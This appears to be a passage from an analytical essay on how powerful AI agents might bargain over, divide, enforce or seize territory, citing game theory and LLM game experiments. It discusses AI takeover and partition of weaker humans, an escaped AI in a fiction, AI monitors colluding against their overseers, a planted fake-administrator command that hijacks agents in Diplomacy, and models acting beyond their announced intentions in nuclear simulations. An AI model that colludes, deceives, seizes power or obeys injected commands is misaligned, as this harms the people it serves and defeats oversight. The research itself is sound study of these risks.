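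It also helps if nobody knows who is ahead. An agent that may be a follower has to worry that someone else's attack is nearly ready, so it has more reason to build defences. In bargaining, by contrast, uncertainty about strength can cause a war. The effects differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the agents can't make deals, partly because of the commitment problem.

Each follower in their model looks after itself. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge argues that followers would do better than this by joining forces against the leader. His evidence comes from empire-building computer games such as Civilization. A player who pulls ahead of computer-controlled opponents keeps growing until nobody can resist. This rarely works against human opponents, who anticipate the threat and form alliances while the leader is still weaker than all of them together. In his experience,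 the players usually settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength, which then fight for the rest of the game.

Millidge admits that the effect was weaker in history. Messages travelled slowly, and rulers wanted things besides power over their neighbours. AI agents could communicate as quickly as players in a game. It is harder to say whether they would care as much about relative power. An agent that only wants a certain amount of energy might let a rival grow in return for a guaranteed supply.

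Games also show how one agent could come to dominate the others, since land brings production, production brings armies, and armies bring more land. Human empires and companies eventually run into trouble because their members pursue their own interests and communicate poorly. Millidge thinks an AI agent could largely avoid both problems, so its growth might continue for much longer. If it did, the leader would absorb the others one by one, without needing a single decisive attack.

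This result requires A to grow faster than B and C, because otherwise they face no deadline. Suppose the three start with 40, 35 and 25. If A doubles every month and the others double every two months, A has more than half the total after about 35 days. If the others don't grow at all, it takes about 18 days. B and C would have to notice the problem, agree to attack and win within that time.

A head start matters in a similar way. Suppose five rivals begin growing three months after A, and all six agents double at the same rate. If a doubling takes six months, A is 1.4 times as strong as each rival and has no chance against all five. If it takes one month, A is eight times as strong as each and can beat them all at once. A needs a lead of about 2.3 doublings to match the five combined. Millidge leans weakly towards slow doublings, partly because training a successor seemed to take three to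 six months when he wrote, and partly because chips and power plants take time to build. He also says such predictions don't deserve much confidence.

I find the coalition argument convincing for leads of less than about two doublings, if the followers trust each other enough to act. Beyond that, it fails even if the followers cooperate perfectly. A can also try to prevent them from cooperating by offering B a large part of C's territory. B should refuse if it expects to be A's next victim, but it might accept if it thinks it could catch up later.

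A leader could also end up with nearly everything while its rivals survive, at peace, on Earth. Millidge suggests that an agent with most of the Sun's energy might stop the others from launching probes. It would have to keep blocking them for thousands or even millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established for anyone to take.

### Weaker parties living in the region

A balance of power protects those who have power, but the rivalries among European states did not keep Africa independent. Between the 1880s and 1914, those states took over nearly all of the continent without going to war with one another over it. Fourteen governments sent delegates to the Berlin conference of 1884–85, which set rules for claiming African coasts, and no African ruler had a seat.

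Peace between strong agents can make this kind of partition easier. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each deters the other from attacking its home. A region worth 100 lies between them. Its inhabitants can't hold out against either agent but can inflict losses of 5 on each. If A and B split the region evenly, each gains 45 net of losses, and neither has to worry that the other will attack its home while its forces are busy.

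The inhabitants could try to exploit the rivalry between A and B by offering A part of the region in return for protection. A would want more than 45. But B would otherwise get nothing, so it can offer A up to 95 in a partition, which is worth 90 to A after its losses. The inhabitants would have to match this by giving A 90, which leaves them 10. That is exactly what the two agents would lose in overcoming them, so the rivalry gains the inhabitants nothing beyond what their own capacity to resist gives them.

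They may do better if they are useful. Suppose they live on land where they produce goods worth 12 to A, while A's machines could produce goods worth 10 there. A gains 2 by leaving them in place. Once better machines can produce 15, A gains 3 by removing them. Goods and labour are therefore poor protection against agents whose machines keep improving. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans".

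Inhabitants are in a stronger position when they can decide which side wins. Suppose winning takes more than half of the total strength, and three agents have strengths of 40, 30 and 20, while the inhabitants have 10. The two smaller agents have only 50, so they need the inhabitants' help to defeat the largest. If the strengths were instead 40, 30 and 25, with 5 for the inhabitants, any two agents could defeat the third without the inhabitants' help. Small shifts in strength can therefore make a weak party's support worthless.

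Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly hopeful on this point. They compare humanity to small states that gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that some of the AI agents might be on humanity's side. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a world that ends up with one agent has a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't share them. In a world with a great many agents, about a tenth would be allies. Whether that is enough depends on whether the other agents need those allies, as in the example with 10 and 5. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI agents.

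Even an ally whose help is essential may get nothing afterwards. Many Native American nations fought alongside Britain in the American War of Independence. In the peace treaty of 1783, which did not mention these nations, Britain gave up its claims to their lands between the Appalachians and the Mississippi.

Finally, two strong agents may leave a region alone because neither can let the other have it. After C's gift in the earlier example, A has 50 units and B has 35. If A took any of C's remaining 15, it could destroy B, so B has to defend C whatever it thinks of C. Siam kept its independence partly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river basin. They still took large areas around the edges, so being a buffer protected the middle of the country much better than the rest.

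A buffer lasts only while stronger powers can't trust each other to divide it. Wagner argues that potential victims often keep their independence because allies can't stop one another from taking advantage of the division, and he suggests the American–Soviet conflict over Germany as a possible example. He concludes that states could become less secure if they got better at making binding agreements. AI agents that could verify each other's promises would find it easier to divide a region without a war, but they would also find it easier to agree to divide territory that belongs to someone else.

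## Who or what could enforce a division?

An *enforcer* is a system or institution that can make the parties keep to a division. Without one, two agents could punish each other for cheating or inspect each other's code before they agree. They could also create an enforcer by merging into a single agent or by building a separate system to uphold the deal.

| Mechanism | What keeps the agents to the deal | Main weak point |
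|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | A cheat loses the future gains from cooperation | Punishment may come too late |
| Inspection of code | Each program complies only if the other will | The code on display may not be the code that runs |
| Merger | One successor holds everything, so nobody is left to cheat | The agents can't take their power back |
| Joint enforcer | A stronger system stops violations | A system that strong could take everything |

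### Punishing a cheat later

Suppose two agents benefit every year from keeping a deal, and either can punish cheating by ending the deal for good. The punishment takes a while to start, because the other agent has to notice the cheating and respond. Let

- c be each agent's yearly gain from the deal, compared with having no deal;
- g be the extra yearly gain from cheating;
- L be the number of years until the punishment starts;
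- δ be the yearly discount factor.

An honest agent gets c every year, which is worth c/(1 − δ) today. A cheat gets c + g for L years and nothing after that, which is worth (c + g)(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if c ≥ (c + g)(1 − δ^L), which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ g/(c + g).

In the earlier example of a truce that limits arms, each agent kept 45 per period while both complied, about 60 if it alone cheated, and 25 once the arms race resumed. The gain from cheating, g, is therefore about 15 per period, and the loss from the renewed arms race, c, is 20, so δ^L must be at least 15/35, or about 0.43. If a period is a year, the truce holds when punishment starts within eight years at a discount factor of 0.9, or within 84 years at 0.99.

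If B responds after one year and the discount factor is 0.9, a single year of renewed arms racing is enough to deter A. A would gain 15 in the year it cheats and lose 20 the next year, which is equivalent to losing 18 immediately. A short punishment is also more credible than a permanent one, because B suffers from the arms race too.

Now suppose B lives in the Andromeda galaxy. News of A's cheating takes 2.5 million years to reach B, and B's response takes at least as long to return, so L is 5 million. If A discounts the future by only one part in a million per year, δ^L is about 0.007. A then complies only if cheating adds less than 0.7 per cent to its gain from the deal. A would keep the arms truce at this distance only if its discount rate were below about one part in 6 million per year.

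Patience alone can't solve this problem. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that the deal ends for some other reason, such as a change in B's goals, even an agent that doesn't discount the future has to act as if it did.

The delay is shorter if each agent wants something done in the other's territory. In the trade Forethought imagines, Earl on Earth runs computations that Andy in Andromeda values, and Andy runs copies of Earl in return. Andy loses as soon as Earl stops, so the punishment doesn't have to travel back to Andromeda. That halves L, and at the same discount rate Andy keeps the deal if cheating adds less than about 9 per cent to his gain. But Earl first has to detect the cheating, and from far away a computer running copies of him probably looks much like a computer running anything else.

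Repeated dealing works much better on Earth. If B can respond within a week and the yearly discount factor is 0.9, cheating would have to bring in almost 500 times as much as the deal does in that week to be worthwhile. But the formula fails if A can use the week to disable B. A's patience then makes no difference, because nobody is left to punish A.

### Reading each other's code

Agents that can't count on later punishment might be able to check in advance what the other will do. Suppose A and B make the decision about arms only once:

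| | B complies | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 45, 45 | 17, 60 |
| A arms | 60, 17 | 25, 25 |

This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each agent does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both would do better by complying than by both arming and getting 25 each.

Suppose each agent writes a program to decide for it, and each program can read the other before acting. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither agent can do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, gave an example in which both agents submit the same program, which complies if the other program is an exact copy of itself and arms otherwise. Two copies comply, so each agent gets 45. If A submits any other program, B's program arms and A gets at most 25.

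Tennenholtz also proved that the programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. The agents must still choose one of these outcomes. If A and B divide a region worth 100 and A can expect 50 from a fight, suitable programs could enforce a share of 55 for A as easily as 65.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that demanding an exact copy is also impractical, because two such programs would arm against each other even if they differed only in how the same rule was written. The paper studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which complies if it can prove that the other program will comply with it.

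Two FairBots comply with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will comply. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that "a proof of X would make X true", it can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both FairBots comply. A proof of X would make X true, because each FairBot complies when it finds a proof that the other will. The system can therefore prove X, and both comply. FairBot never complies with a program that arms against it, provided the logic it uses is sound.

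FairBot also complies with a program that always complies, although it could get 60 instead of 45 by arming. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but arms against programs that always comply. If AI agents adopted PrudentBot's rule, they could keep the peace with each other and still seize territory from anyone who was unconditionally peaceful.

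Analysing another program is difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, since each simulation contains another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what it does. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs finish after an average of 20 runs. An agent that always arms against this program gets only about 27, so it gains little from the occasional unconditional cooperation.

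This method can fail with three agents because each program has to simulate two others. Each run then leads to 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Agents may also see only part of each other's code. Suppose B recognizes in advance with probability t that A will arm, and otherwise B complies. Arming is then worth 25t + 60(1 − t) to A, compared with 45 for complying, so A complies if t is at least 43 per cent. The threshold is the same as before because an unreliable inspection weakens the punishment in the same way as a delay.

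Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study partial transparency more generally. In their model, each program acts on a belief about which program it faces. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread at the expense of others. They see this mainly as a warning, because AI systems meant to check each other's work might use what they know about each other to collude against the people relying on them.

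All these results assume that the program an agent shows is the program that makes its decisions. A could show B a peaceful program and run another one on hidden machines, or replace the program after B's inspection. A digital fingerprint would confirm that two files match, but A could send the right fingerprint from a machine that doesn't control its weapons. B therefore needs to check the hardware, confirm that it controls everything A could attack with, and keep checking. The agents could build this hardware together, but they would then be close to building a joint enforcer.

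### Merging into one agent

A and B could instead build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals and hand everything over to it. They would instruct it to maximize

w × (A's satisfaction) + (1 − w) × (B's satisfaction),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The successor has no reason to cheat either of them, because it wants exactly what the agreement tells it to want. It also wouldn't need a border or two opposing armies, and it could use each part of the region for whichever goal benefits more.

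The weights can reflect bargaining power. The agents first negotiate a division as if they would stay separate, then choose the weights that would lead the successor to pick that division. Suppose each agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share. If they agree on 60–40 in A's favor, A's weight, w, must be about 0.55. If A is strong enough to negotiate 80–20, w must be about 0.67.

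Giving the successor a weighted mix of A's and B's goals doesn't divide the region if each agent's satisfaction grows in proportion to its territory. The successor would give A the whole region if A's goals had a weight above one half, and give B the whole region if they had a weight below one half. The agents can instead draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that the successor serves only A's goals and a 40 per cent chance that it serves only B's. On average, A then gets 60 per cent of the region and B gets 40 per cent. The loser can't attack afterwards, as it might after a draw for a launch site, because the successor already holds everything the loser could attack with.

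The weights also have no definite meaning until the agents agree on how to measure satisfaction. If B multiplied its reported satisfaction by ten, the successor would give A only about 1.5 instead of 60. The agents could fix a common scale by scoring a fight as 0 and control of the whole region as 1 for each of them. B could still lie about how much it values the outcomes in between, unless A can inspect B's goals.

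Setting weights by bargaining power also rewards threats. In an earlier example, a weapon that would make war worse for both agents raised A's share under Nash's solution from 60 to 63. A merger would avoid the losses from using the weapon, but A would keep the extra share permanently, so each agent has a reason to arm before merger talks begin.

The handover is dangerous too. Suppose A has 60 units of resources and B has 40, and both transfer the same fraction to the successor at the same time. The successor matches A's remaining strength once each has handed over three eighths of its resources. Until then, A is stronger than either B or the successor alone, and could break off and attack. An agent that secretly kept back a copy of itself and some machines might attack later.

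The agents also have to describe their goals well enough to build them into another system. People who have debated such mergers online disagree about whether advanced AI systems will have explicit goals that can simply be added together. One answer is that an agent would want to make its goals explicit anyway, to protect them from drifting. Another is that agents could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it, as people might. That seems possible, but each agent would have to trust the training, and a mistake would affect everything the agent owned.

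### Building a joint enforcer

Instead of merging fully, the agents could keep their own goals and territories and create another system to uphold the division. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a deal. It is fiction written to explore certain assumptions, and it does not derive the agents' shares from a formal model.

Three AI systems divide space in the story. Deep-2, which has great influence over the Chinese government, gets 50 per cent. Its ally Agent-4, which has escaped from an American company, gets 25 per cent. Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 leave Earth to Elara-3.

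In the story, Deep-2 and Agent-4 get three quarters of space even though they would probably lose a war. This is partly because Elara-3 is risk-averse and partly because it wants to avoid the death and destruction of war. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a more powerful government.

Risk aversion alone probably can't explain why Elara-3 would accept only 25 per cent. Shortly before the deal, Deep-2 and Agent-4 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Suppose this leaves Elara-3 with a 90 per cent chance of keeping everything. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, going to war is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 81 per cent. To accept 25 per cent, it would also have to expect the war to destroy 40 per cent of the satisfaction it would get from owning everything. That may be reasonable if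 Elara-3 cares much more about the people on Earth than about distant stars. The other two care little about Earth, so they can offer Elara-3 something it values highly by leaving Earth alone, while giving up little themselves.

The three systems jointly design an enforcer called Consensus-1. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so they arrange for factories to make new chips that can run nothing else. This takes about a year, during which governments shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and inspect the rest to ensure that nobody trains a stronger system. The freeze addresses the commitment problem because none of the three can easily outgrow the others before the enforcer is ready, but it is extremely expensive and hidden computers could defeat it.

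The shares might not last without Consensus-1, even if each system's strength equalled its share. Deep-2 would then be exactly as strong as the other two combined, so slightly faster growth would let it defeat them both, as in the earlier example with three agents.

In the story, the systems' shares don't match their strength. Elara-3 has the most computing power and could soon become strong enough to defeat the other two. It would then have little reason to let them keep 75 per cent of space. The deal therefore needs an enforcer at least until the three have settled their territories. After that, distance might protect them if defending is easier than attacking between stars.

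The designers of Consensus-1 are not entirely sure that they have built the agreement into its goals. If they have failed, the result could be disastrous, because Consensus-1 controls most of the world's AI chips. A weaker enforcer would be less dangerous, but it couldn't stop the strongest party from cheating. The story's author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse and lead to a world war. He says he let it hold largely because that was easier to model.

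*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar system as the centrepiece of a US-China treaty to prevent an all-out race to build superintelligent AI. The proposal assumes that developers have basically learned how to train AI systems they can trust, and the scenario shows why that assumption matters so much.

### A monitor on every probe

An enforcer based on Earth couldn't police a distant star. Even the nearest is more than four light-years away, so a colony could do whatever it wanted for years before Earth found out. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

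In August 2026, Forethought proposed sending the enforcer along. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", a name that comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. The scheme would work like this:

1. Before anyone leaves, people agree on a short list of rules, such as respecting property, not endangering the rest of the universe and not creating suffering on an enormous scale.
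2. The monitor on each probe keeps a decisive advantage over the colony that the probe founds. This may require it to watch the growth of industry and the creation of new AI systems.
3. It lets new probes leave only if they carry a copy of the monitor and obey any limits on racing.
4. It receives changes to the rules from a legitimate authority, and can also enforce contracts between colonies if they ask it to.

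A monitor could uphold a division between A and B by stopping A's colonies from launching probes at B's stars. Punishment would not have to cross space, so L in the formula for repeated dealing would fall from millions of years to the time the monitor needed to notice a launch. Slow probes and those that can't reproduce might be exempt. But the monitors would have to leave with the first probes capable of winning a race, since later monitors might never catch up.

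Forethought discusses three main objections to its own proposal, including that a bad set of rules could become permanent. Rules that were too strict or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but if people could change them easily, someone might rewrite them for their own purposes. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection, which might mean delaying expansion. Even then, someone has to control the updates, and an agent that captured the legitimate authority could use the monitors against everyone else.

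Identical monitors could also share a flaw that affects every settled star. Using different designs reduces that danger but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using one design means a 1 per cent chance that every monitor fails. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails, though probably only in a small fraction of colonies. Different designs are therefore safer if the main danger is that colonies will steal territory, but a single design is safer if one rogue colony could destroy the universe.

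The monitors would have to be extremely reliable. If people settled a million stars in each of a billion galaxies, there would be 10^15 monitors, one for each star. The expected number of failures would be below one only if each monitor's chance of ever failing were below one in 10^15. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today, but suggests that back-ups, error correction and formally verified software may eventually come close enough.

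The remaining objection is surveillance. A monitor might have to inspect every large industrial site in its star system, as well as computers that could cause extreme suffering. Forethought says monitors should otherwise leave people alone, and could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. A colony could still create suffering within its own galaxy after that. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the monitors would enforce only the agreed rules.

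The agents would also have to accept the monitors before expanding. An agent that expected to reach the stars first would give up much of its advantage by agreeing, and might demand a larger share in return. The agents would still have to bargain over which division the monitors enforce.

### Dividing space in stages

Forethought took the idea from the space-governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligent AI until 2040. AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement discusses how to divide space among people, but several of the problems it raises would also arise among AI agents.

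*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes a suggestion to distribute 10 per cent of space at first, another 10 per cent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. It also reports the supplement's warning that people who expect shares to follow bargaining power will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

Releasing territory in stages wouldn't necessarily reduce that competition. In the earlier model of arming, two equal agents each spent 25 to contest a region worth 100. If they contested ten tranches worth 10 each, each agent would spend 2.5 per tranche, which is still 25 in total. They might spend more on the early tranches if winning those helped them to win the later ones. But if strength decided only the first tranche, and the rest were divided equally or by lottery, each agent would spend 2.5 in total. An enforcer would have to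 keep everyone out of the remaining 90 per cent until it was released, possibly for thousands of years.

The scenario also lets people sell their shares of space. The critique objects that a few buyers could end up with most of the space, as happened with Russia's privatization vouchers. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, while the critique would ban sales. Among AI agents, a ban would also stop one agent from using threats to make another "sell" its territory, but it would rule out trades that both wanted.

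Another problem with equal shares is that an agent could copy itself to claim more. If A made nine copies of itself and B made none, A would get ten of the eleven shares. A commenter on the critique raised this danger, and its author suggested counting all copies of an individual as one. An enforcer would then need a test for whether two AI systems are still the same agent, and copies that had lived apart for centuries could reasonably claim to be different agents.

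## What do experiments with present AI agents show?

No AI agent yet holds territory of its own, so the nearest evidence comes from games. In 2017 the DeepMind researcher Julien Perolat and colleagues trained simple software agents to gather a shared resource, and some learned to keep rivals out of the patches they harvested. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Cicero (2022) reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and alliances, after extensive training on games between people.

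More recent experiments mostly use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher describes the game in writing and asks the model for a move. Nobody has trained these models for that game, so their play depends on their general training and the wording of the description.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave two agents, both run by the same model, a choice between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and last doing nothing while the other attacked. This ranking matches a Prisoner's Dilemma, but any attack ended the game. If neither attacked, the game continued for up to ten periods, though the agents did not know how many there would be.

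Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages. Each of four models played every version 20 times, for 320 games in total. The table shows the share of games that ended in war. The rates for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

| Model | Two agents, unknown end | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
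|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars started in the first period, before either agent had done anything the other could react to. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet argued that many periods of peace would be worth more than one successful attack. Both arguments can be sound, because when the agents don't know when the game will end, it can have both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, as can the earlier game in which agents attacked out of fear.

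Adding a third agent raised the war rate by 16.3 percentage points, partly because a game counts as a war if any one agent attacks, so war becomes more likely with more agents even if none becomes more aggressive. If agents had attacked independently and as often as they did in pairs, the rate would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. Most of the remaining ten points come from Sonnet, which fought in six of its 20 three-agent games and in none of its two-agent games. The result fits the idea that peace is harder to keep among three agents, but the evidence is weak. The experiment doesn't test coalition theory, because two agents had no way to join forces against the third.

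When the agents knew which period would be the last, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars started in the first period. Many agents reasoned backwards from the last period, as in the earlier truce with a known end date.

That argument doesn't necessarily apply here. An agent that broke the truce went on to an arms race, but an agent that attacks in this game gives up all the remaining periods of peace. Suppose a successful attack is worth 4, peace 3, mutual attack 2 and being attacked 1, and payoffs add up over time. An agent that attacks a peaceful partner in period 9 gets 4. If it waits and both attack in period 10, it gets 3 + 2 = 5, so peace can last until the final period. If a successful attack were worth 3, peace 1 and mutual attack 0, attacking in period 9 would bring 3 and waiting would bring 1, so the argument for immediate war would hold. Chupilkin's prompt gave only the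 ranking of the outcomes. Gemini nevertheless concluded that immediate attack was the only rational strategy, and it may have been repeating a textbook argument instead of analysing the game.

Letting agents send messages reduced the war rate by 22.5 points. Some agents pledged restraint, and one run by GPT-5 proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a period in advance. But the whole reduction came in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages, when the number of wars started fell from 51 to 33. The prospect of talking, or just the mention of messages in the prompt, seems to have mattered more than anything the agents said.

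Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by their main argument. In the basic version, 51 per cent argued for testing cooperation and 28 per cent for striking first as a precaution. These shares overstate how peaceful the agents were, because a game with ten periods of peace produced 20 explanations, while a war in the first period produced two. With three agents, the share arguing for a precautionary strike rose to 34 per cent. The share that reasoned backwards from the last period rose from about 1 to 27 per cent when the agents knew when the game would end, and messages raised the share that focused on trust and signalling from 5 to 14 per cent.

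### Choosing what is best for both

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on a wider set of games. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The researchers then measured how often a model playing both sides reached the outcome with the highest total payoff:

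| Game | The difficulty | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both, but risky for a side that tries it alone | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
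| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to agree, but on different options | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | None; included as a check | 28 | 100% |

The overall figure of 61 per cent doesn't measure how well the models reason, because game theory predicts defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defection counts as a failure here. The models also differ widely, with Claude 4.5 Opus reaching the best joint outcome in 98 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 per cent.

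Battle of the Sexes is the closest of these games to a dispute over which rule of fair division to use. The models picked the same option 47 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins. They could not talk before choosing, whereas most real negotiators could.

Small changes in presentation had large effects. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium move, defection, in about 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. A model that cooperates when a story casts it as a defence minister may therefore defect when it is given the same problem as a table of payoffs.

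The researchers also told six of the models that the players could use messages, contracts, penalties, side payments or a trusted mediator. The mediator, which recommended a move to each player privately, raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, disasters rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because a model often stood firm when it learned that the other side would give way, and both sides did this. Kokotajlo's worry about commitment races rests on the same incentive.

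The mediator's success is weaker evidence of whether a joint enforcer would work, because the mediator existed only as a few lines in the prompt that described it as trustworthy. Real agents would have to build an enforcer and find out whether they could trust it.

### Language models play Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe before the First World War. They can make promises to each other, but the rules don't enforce them. Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored better, but they still had trouble with the rules, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders. This was still progress from a few months earlier, when *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested couldn't win even a minimal one-player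 version.

One of the strongest players, OpenAI's o3, stayed on good terms with the others even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether it might be doing less well because it was reluctant to take territory from allies, so they repeated the test without negotiation. o3's lead over the other top model, Kimi-K2, grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. A point is worth about one supply centre or one more year of survival. Alliances may therefore restrain expansion even when nobody can enforce them, but this comparison involves only two models.

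Another test put Turkey in a position where every other player considered it an enemy and gave it one phase of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command hidden in a message worked about as often as the best of these methods and changed attitudes more than twice as much. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all the targets, and stronger models might not obey such a command. Bargaining theory does not account for one agent hijacking another, but AI agents may have to plan for it.

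The prompt's wording also affected results here. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France under the original instructions, and nine of ten when the prompt told players their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards".

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended and then simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announcements. Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious actions went further than it had announced.

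At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making some moves more violent. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals include them.

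Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The rules probably explain much of this. Each turn, territory moved to whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough of it won outright. Backing down therefore meant losing territory, and the models had no option to divide it. So the results don't show that threats would fail against AI agents in general.

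GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. This fits the theory, since an agent that will soon lose for good has little reason to hold back. But the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

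One researcher found the reasoning behind preventive war in every one of his games about a shift in power. This agreement with theory is less impressive than it looks, because the scenario given to the players already included the statement that "this opportunity may not come again".

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons once the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson made only a few runs and can't tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't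 De-escalate*, instead attribute escalation to training texts, which they think contain far more about coercion than about calming a crisis.

Models also escalate less when they answer a single question instead of playing against an opponent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and none recommended use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Payne's games had about 31 choices each across both sides. If every choice had carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the models would have used nuclear weapons in about 45 per cent of games, but they did so in 95 per cent. The remaining gap must come from other differences between the studies,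 such as the opponent, the rules or the choice of models.

### What carries over to more powerful agents

A model that loses one of these games keeps its hardware and its copies, and it won't meet the same opponent again next year with less territory. The experiments can therefore show how a model reasons about payoffs that a prompt describes, but not what an agent would risk for computing power it really needed. This is a serious gap if deterrence depends on what an agent fears losing.

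The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about war and game theory. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model's behavior can match a theory simply because the theory was in its training data. League and Dawson point out that more repetitions don't help, because every run of the same model has the same bias.

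A model may also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to a model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models gave the highest share of nuclear recommendations when advising North Korea. An agent whose choices depend this much on chance and on how the situation is described doesn't have the single consistent scale of value that bargaining models assume. A more capable agent might be more consistent, but we can't tell from these studies.

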